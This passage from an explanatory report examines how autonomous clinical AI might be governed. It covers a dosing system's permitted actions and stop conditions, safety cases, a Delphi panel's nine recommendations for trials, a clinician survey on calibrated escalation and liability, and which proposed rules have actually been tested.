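| Patients | Adults aged 40 to 75 who have taken 5 mg a day for at least four weeks. Nobody who is pregnant or has heart failure or serious liver disease |
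| Permitted actions | Raise the dose once, to 10 mg, if home readings average between 135/85 and 160/100 over a week. Return to 5 mg if the patient reports swollen ankles |
| Forbidden actions | Start, stop or switch any drug |
| Stop and call a clinician | Any reading of 180/110 or more, or an upper number below 100. Fainting, chest pain, a new medicine or fewer than 12 readings in the week |
| Suspend the whole service | An untested software update, a serious injury under investigation, or no nurse available to answer alerts within a day |
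| Remaining risks | The patient has been skipping tablets, so a higher dose is too strong once they take it properly. The cuff is the wrong size. Another clinic changes a different blood pressure drug in the same week |

The safety case would then have to support a claim, such as that raising the dose under these rules is at least as safe as waiting three months for an appointment. Evidence could include a silent trial comparing the software's proposed changes with clinicians' decisions, drills to time nurses' responses, and counts of falls and fainting compared with usual care. The safety case would also have to address the skipped tablets. The software could ask about missed doses before each increase, but some patients won't admit to them, so part of that risk would remain.

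The main advantage of tying permission to an argument is that it shows when permission should end. If the clinic loses its nurse over a holiday, the software is just as accurate, but the claim that someone will respond within a day is now false. The service should then drop to A2, with a doctor confirming each change, or stop. In their paper on long-running agents, Liu and Liu add that the argument can also stop holding for a single patient. Someone who loses a lot of weight or becomes frail may no longer be a safe candidate, even though the software and its rules are unchanged. They also want a record of unfinished duties and who is responsible for them, kept through software updates and handovers. In their warfarin example, this record would have shown that a blood test was missing.

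A company can write a safety case just to justify a decision it has already made. An outside reviewer who can reject the safety case would reduce that danger. So would rules that stop the system under set conditions without requiring a meeting.

### What experts want from trials

Evidence for a safety case has to come from trials. For *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked experts how to run these trials ethically. They used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer a survey, see a summary of the answers and respond again. This lets them change their minds without deferring to the most senior member. The 14 panellists included ophthalmologists, bioethicists, AI and policy specialists, two patient advocates and one person from industry. Over six months they completed two surveys about a trial of autonomous eye screening in young people, then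 held a video meeting. A statement counted as a consensus if at least 80% agreed with it.

The panel produced nine recommendations:

1. Compare the training data with the patients in the trial, and identify gaps before enrolment.
2. Plan subgroup analyses, and define what difference between groups would require a change, closer monitoring or a decision not to use the AI.
3. Include sites like those where clinics will use it.
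4. Identify barriers that could worsen health inequities, and plan how to reduce them.
5. Document how patients, clinicians or communities shaped the trial.
6. Explain the AI's role in consent forms, and any other use of patients' data.
7. Compare the AI with current care, including outcomes that matter to patients.
8. Check whether patients can get follow-up care.
9. Assess whether costs shift to patients, clinics or poorly funded health systems.

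The panellists disagreed about whether AI trials raise new ethical problems or only familiar ones, and about whether finding disease is worthwhile if patients can't get treatment. Some feared a cheaper tier of care in which poorer patients see only the software.

The recommendations are sensible, but they come from a small group. Only ten people answered the second survey on time, so agreement among eight was enough for a consensus. All the panellists worked in the United States. Two of the study's coauthors, Abràmoff and Wolf, have run trials of IDx-DR, the software that the example was based on. Abràmoff also has a financial stake in it.

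The recommendations also do not specify the numbers that are hardest to set. Sullivan (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, argues that a trial protocol should fix thresholds and responses before anyone sees the results, because otherwise investigators can decide afterwards that a 10-point gap between groups was acceptable. She argues that the protocol should also state who can suspend the system, who pays for follow-up care and which software changes require new tests. She also wants trials to compare the whole course of care with and without the AI, not just accuracy.

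### What prescribers say about escalation and liability

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs, three quarters of them physicians. At most 5% supported letting AI write new prescriptions or refill high-risk drugs without a clinician's approval. Support was highest for refills of low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for patients without complex conditions and 14% for patients with them.

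The survey's main subject was calibrated escalation, in which the AI passes a case to a clinician whenever its confidence falls below a set level, and its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The right level depends on what is at stake. Suppose a clinician would catch the error. If p is the chance that the AI's action is seriously wrong, H the harm that would follow and C the cost of involving the clinician, the AI should act alone only when:

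p × H < C, or p < C / H

If a serious error is 2,000 times as bad as interrupting a clinician, the AI should act alone only when the chance of such an error is below 0.05%. An overconfident model breaks this rule without anyone noticing. If the true risk is 0.5% when the model reports 0.05%, acting alone does ten times as much expected harm as an interruption would.

About 67% of respondents chose the strongest answer, which was not to permit AI to prescribe without calibrated escalation. On a five-point scale comparing each system with one that never escalates, respondents rated a calibrated system 3.7 and an uncalibrated one 2.1. They apparently think an unreliable warning is worse than none, perhaps because it creates false confidence. Only 5.3% thought AI companies should be mainly responsible for setting the threshold.

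Respondents wanted different information after an escalation depending on why the AI was unsure. When the evidence supported several treatments, 71% wanted a comparison of the options. When the AI had seen too few similar patients, only 37% wanted a comparison, and 47% wanted just the clinical data, with no recommendation. The preference for data alone is reasonable given the evidence on automation bias, because the AI's guess about an unfamiliar case can still sway the doctor.

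Respondents also divided responsibility for a serious drug reaction in four invented cases. In every case, they assigned more to the developer, regulator and health system than to the clinician and patient, though the gap was narrowest when an uncertain AI had escalated the decision to a clinician who agreed with it. Patients got the least blame, even though they had consented. One respondent would never use AI if clinicians bore any of the blame for its mistakes.

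The survey by LaRocco and colleagues doesn't quite establish their conclusion that clinicians accept more liability when the AI reveals its uncertainty. In the cases where the AI communicated its confidence, it also escalated and the clinician approved the prescription, and that approval alone could explain the extra responsibility. The 67% who wouldn't permit AI prescribing without escalation may include people who oppose it altogether, since they could truthfully give the same answer. Most respondents came from one university hospital system, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

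### Which rules anyone has tested

Nobody has tested the licensing plans in patient care. The federal office does not exist, and the Idaho and Iowa bills failed. The scope of practice and the safety case are also untested as ways of governing autonomous clinical AI, and Liu and Liu call for independent studies of whether they are workable and how they affect patients. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes that AI progress from monitoring to reviewed recommendations and then to limited action, but it does not report a trial of this design.

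Some of these rules have more evidence behind them than others. Products regulated as medical devices, including IDx-DR and automated insulin pumps, have gone through clinical trials. Hospitals have used the sepsis model COMPOSER, which withholds a score when a patient differs too much from its training data. However, the study of patient outcomes did not separate the effect of withholding scores from the effect of the alarm. Utah is testing staged physician review without a comparison group.

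LaRocco and colleagues know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing. In it, an algorithm called daGOAT used laboratory results to prescribe a drug that prevents a dangerous immune reaction after a transplant, and physicians could veto its prescriptions. They evidently don't count the Stanford insulin assistant, which changed doses using fixed rules.

Testing whether a rule prevents rare injuries would take a very large trial, but a regulator could test the stop conditions now. It could send simulated patients through a live service, some with dangerous readings or missing results, and measure how many the software escalates to a clinician and how long the clinician takes to respond. It could also stage a serious fault and measure how long the company takes to suspend the service at every clinic.
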